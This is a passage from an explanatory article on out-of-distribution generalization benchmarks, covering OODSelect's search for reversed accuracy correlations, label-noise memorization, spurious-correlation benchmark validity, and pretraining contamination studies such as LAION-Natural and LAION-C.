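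Suppose three models have in-distribution accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90%. On eight images from a new environment, they get four, five and six right, so the better models do better there too. But on two of those images, the weakest model gets both right, the middle one gets one right and the best one gets neither. OODSelect searches for such images on a large scale.

Trying every possible subset would take too long. The procedure instead gives each image j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1 and uses gradient descent to minimize

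corr(acc_ID, acc_s) + λ(S − Σ sⱼ)².

The first term is the correlation, across models, between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on the weighted images. The second keeps the total weight close to S, the number of images the researcher wants. To check the result, the team measured the correlation again on models it had not used in the selection.

The table shows the largest subset the team found for each dataset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

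| Dataset | Full OOD test set | Largest subset with a negative correlation | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77 |
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47 |
| Tumor slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41 |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 | 30 |
| Tumor slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27 |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25 |
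| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6 |

On the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 for the full set and −0.60 for the selected 77%. Models that did better overall did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura, the membrane around the lungs. In PACS, the correlation reversed in only a small subset.

A procedure that searches for negative correlations might find them by chance, so the team ran several controls. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The images that models misclassified most often had a correlation near zero, so OODSelect had not simply picked the hardest ones. Choosing the images least like the training data, as measured by CLIP features, usually gave positive correlations. The negative correlations weakened but persisted when the models used for selection and those used for testing came from different architecture families.

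These controls don't fully rule out wrong labels. If a test image of a cat is labeled "dog", a better model is more likely to say "cat" and be marked wrong. The control with the most misclassified images would miss this if weak models sometimes guess "dog". Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, discarded 12.4% of VLCS because too many of its labels were wrong. But OODSelect's subset of VLCS is more than twice the size of the discarded portion. And among models like CLIP that had not trained on the benchmark's training images, those with higher in-distribution accuracy did better on the selected images, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. Wrong labels should have hurt the better models in this group too.

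Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues warned against reading those correlations as evidence that CLIP-like models are robust. Such models may have seen the public test images in training. Even if they had not, they were not trained on the benchmark's training set, so its distinction between in-distribution and out-of-distribution images does not apply to them. The result still fits the view that the failures come from what a model learns from a particular training set.

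The team could rarely identify the shortcut. It used AI models to describe how the selected images differed from the rest, which produced descriptions such as "motion blur" and "extreme weather conditions", but the approach did not work consistently. A negative correlation also doesn't show how much accuracy falls, because a small decline can produce as strong a correlation as a large one. The preprint concluded that the positive correlation on benchmarks is "often" an artifact of averaging over different kinds of examples, while the abstract in the conference proceedings makes the weaker claim that it "can be" one.

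### Label noise

Wrong labels in the training data can also reverse the line. Sanyal and colleagues showed this in 2024 by fine-tuning more than 400 pretrained networks on a version of the WILDS satellite images in which the type of building or land use is linked to the region of the world in the training data. For some of the networks, they corrupted training labels with a probability of 0.5.

Among networks that completely memorized noisy labels, those with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse on the ordinary WILDS test. The correlation between in-distribution accuracy and test performance was positive with clean labels, and weaker but still positive when networks trained on noisy labels stopped before memorizing them. On Colored MNIST, too, the correlation was positive with little label noise and negative with a lot.

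Memorizing a wrong label requires a model to use some feature that sets that example apart, and most such features have nothing to do with the task. Each gets a small weight, but a shift that moves many of them in the wrong direction can outweigh the real signal. For a linear model, Sanyal and colleagues proved that the shift makes a previously correct positive prediction wrong with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

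Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²).

Here k is the number of irrelevant features the model uses, and τ and M are the smallest and largest magnitudes of their weights. On average, the shift pushes against those weights by at least γ, and σ measures how much the shift varies. C is the model's highest score for any positive example, and the bound applies when C is at most kτγ.

Suppose every irrelevant feature has a weight of 0.1, C = 1, γ = 0.5 and σ = 1. The bound is zero with 20 irrelevant features, 71% with 40, and 99.6% with 80. A larger dataset with the same rate of label errors contains more errors to memorize, so the model uses more irrelevant features. In the paper's simulations with noisy labels, more data raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy. Collecting more data therefore has limits as a strategy, at least for models that train until they fit every label.

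The clean satellite images also complicate the use of accuracy on the line as a diagnostic. Sanyal and colleagues had deliberately put a spurious correlation in the training data, but the line was still positive. Either the change in the test was too small to hurt the models that relied on the correlation, or the models relied on it to a similar degree. The experiment shows that the reversal is possible but not that it is common, because corrupting half of all labels adds far more noise than most developers would accept.

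### Benchmarks that do contain spurious correlations

Some benchmarks deliberately include a spurious correlation and score a method by its accuracy on the group where it does worst, such as land birds photographed over water in Waterbirds. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that these benchmarks often give conflicting results about which methods work. In published results, the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++.

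They proposed three requirements. Ordinary training should do much worse on some groups than on others, since otherwise there is no failure to fix. Different methods should get different scores. And the benchmark should agree most with others whose spurious correlations make the task about equally hard. They measured that difficulty with

K = log [P(worst group's labels | reweighted model) / P(worst group's labels | ordinary model)].

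The reweighted model is trained with more weight on examples from small groups, which discourages it from using the shortcut. If the reweighted model assigns a probability of 60% to a test example's correct label and the ordinary model assigns 20%, K for that example is log 3, or about 1.1. A K near zero means that avoiding the shortcut makes almost no difference.

The table's second and third numeric columns are standard deviations in accuracy. The last column shows how quickly a benchmark's agreement with other benchmarks falls as the difference between their K values grows, so higher is better.

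| Benchmark | K | Spread across groups, ordinary training (points) | Spread across methods (points) | Agreement with similar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| CelebA (faces) | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
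| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

ImageNetBG met none of the requirements, and MultiNLI met the first two but not the third. Only a few of the 22 methods worked well across different tasks. Bell and colleagues advised developers to choose a method using the benchmark whose K is closest to that of their own data.

So replacing misspecified benchmarks with ones that had known shortcuts would not have settled which method safety researchers should use, because the recommended method depended on the benchmark. Computing K also requires knowing the spurious feature and labeling examples by it, so a developer who can compute K already knows much of what an invariance method is supposed to discover.

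### Pretraining on the test styles

After the Instagram and CLIP experiments, researchers had a different doubt about the benchmarks. They suspected that pretrained models do well on drawings because their web data contained drawings.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) used LAION, a public collection of web images with captions, to test whether CLIP does well on images such as sketches because its training data contains similar kinds of images. An earlier study had removed training images that closely resembled those in the test sets, and CLIP still did well after retraining. But removing close matches to a particular sketch can leave many other sketches in the training set. At least 6.4% of the images in the earlier study's cleaned dataset, or about 12 million, were drawings, paintings or other renditions.

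The team labeled 19,000 random LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by whether they preserved fine texture. It then trained classifiers to sort the rest, setting their thresholds to reach 98% precision for each category on a validation set. Of about 200 million images, at least 7.9% were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. The classifiers picked out 57 million natural images, called LAION-Natural.

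CLIP models trained only on LAION-Natural did noticeably worse on renditions than CLIP's reputation suggested. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that exposure to the test styles explains a significant portion of CLIP's performance, and that training on web data creates an "illusion" of OOD generalization. The remaining performance may still be slightly inflated, because if 2% of LAION-Natural is in the wrong category, about 1.1 million of its images are not natural photographs. In several test sets, at least 5% of the images came from the opposite category, so the team cleaned those too.

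The finding matters for shifts that nobody has collected examples of, because it removes much of the evidence that pretraining prepares a model for them. A developer who only wants a model to recognize drawings can collect drawings to train it on.

Teterwak and colleagues asked a related question about methods that fine-tune CLIP on several domains. Newer methods had scored much higher on DomainBed's datasets, but they also started from stronger models. Before fine-tuning CLIP, the team measured how closely its representation of each test image matched its representation of the correct label, such as "a photo of a dog". The fine-tuned model was nearly always right when the match was close, but its accuracy could be almost zero when the match was poor. The presence of a similar-looking image in the pretraining data was a much weaker predictor of success.

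They then split five DomainBed datasets into well-matched and poorly matched images. Every method they tested did badly on the poorly matched images, and a recent method did slightly worse there than a combination of older ones. On the well-matched images, some methods beat a model trained on the test domain. Fine-tuning on several domains therefore seems to preserve what CLIP learned in pretraining more than it adds features that carry over to new domains.

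The split is somewhat circular because it separates images that CLIP nearly recognizes from those it doesn't, so the second group is bound to be harder. It also depends on a threshold that the team chose by eye. But if newer methods had been effective at learning stable features, they should have made progress on the harder group over the years, and they did not.

Smaller pretraining datasets can distort comparisons too. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) raised the possibility that supervised ImageNet pretraining, which DomainBed used, leaks information about the test data. It recommended pretraining without labels or training from scratch, and evaluating on several test domains.

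### ImageNet-C after web-scale training

ImageNet-C has the same problem as the tests on drawings. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) searched LAION for the kinds of corruption in ImageNet-C and easily found noisy, blurred, snowy and pixelated pictures. Training on web images therefore exposes a model to most of these corruptions, which were new to models trained only on ImageNet's photographs.

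LAION-C uses six artificial distortions that should be very rare online. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of smaller pictures with matching colors, and another breaks it into bent vertical lines. The others add stickers, geometric shapes, digital glitches or a checkerboard of light and dark squares. LAION-C is farther from LAION than ImageNet-C is, at about 70 compared with about 40 on a standard measure of distance between image collections, computed from CLIP's features.

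Scores for the 58 vision models in the study varied much more on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C, where many models scored near the maximum. Nineteen people also viewed distorted images in a laboratory, and the best models matched or beat the best of them. Earlier models had not done this on earlier tests. Since these distortions rarely occur in the training data, familiarity with the test cannot explain the models' performance against people. Large-scale training seems to give models some ability to handle new distortions.

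LAION-C makes the images unfamiliar but does not change which cues go with which labels. Li, Klein and colleagues describe it as covariate shift. So LAION-C corrects for contamination but, like ImageNet-C, does not test whether a model relies on spurious correlations.

### Whether harmful shifts are common

One reply to the audits is that a correlation isn't spurious in any sense that matters to a developer if it holds across all the available data. On this view, benchmarks in which correlations never reverse are realistic.

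In the chest tube example, the lung-only model guards against a reversed link. It is 34.1 points more accurate than the model that weights both scores equally where the link reverses, but 6.9 points less accurate where the link keeps 90% of its strength. If every new hospital were one of these two kinds, the equal-weight model would be more accurate on average as long as fewer than about one in six had a reversed link. A hospital that cared mainly about finding untreated patients might still prefer the lung-only model, because those patients have no tube yet.

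The reply is strongest against constructed shifts, because few developers will encounter a color that agrees with the label 90% of the time in training and 10% in use. It is weaker against OODSelect, whose images all come from standard test sets. The selected X-rays made up 77% of the test set, so such patients are not rare, even though no hospital will receive only those X-rays. As Salaudeen and colleagues pointed out, a bias that exists everywhere will also appear in every naturally collected test set, where it can raise average accuracy while harming the people the model misclassifies. It is still uncertain how many of the failures found with OODSelect come from shortcuts.

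### What misspecification implies for invariance methods

On a misspecified benchmark, even a perfect invariance method should lose to ERM. At the hospital where s is 0.9, a method that learned to ignore the tube completely would score 84.1%, while a model that used it would score 91.0%. Losing to ERM there would not show whether the invariance method had worked, because a method that had failed to train would lose as well.

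Support for invariance methods therefore has to come from tests with a harmful shift, and the methods have done poorly on those tests. When DomainBed reversed the correlation between color and label in Colored MNIST, invariant risk minimization (IRM) succeeded only with settings that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had chosen using labels from the test domain.

*Domain Generalization* (2025) likewise argues that ERM's reputation rests mainly on datasets with covariate shift. On language and vision tasks where p(y|x) differed between domains, ERM on pooled data did worse than a version of ERM that was also given information about each example's domain. ERM's failure under such a shift doesn't mean that invariance is the right replacement, because the better version adapts its predictions to the domain, whereas IRM is meant to find one rule that is best in every domain.
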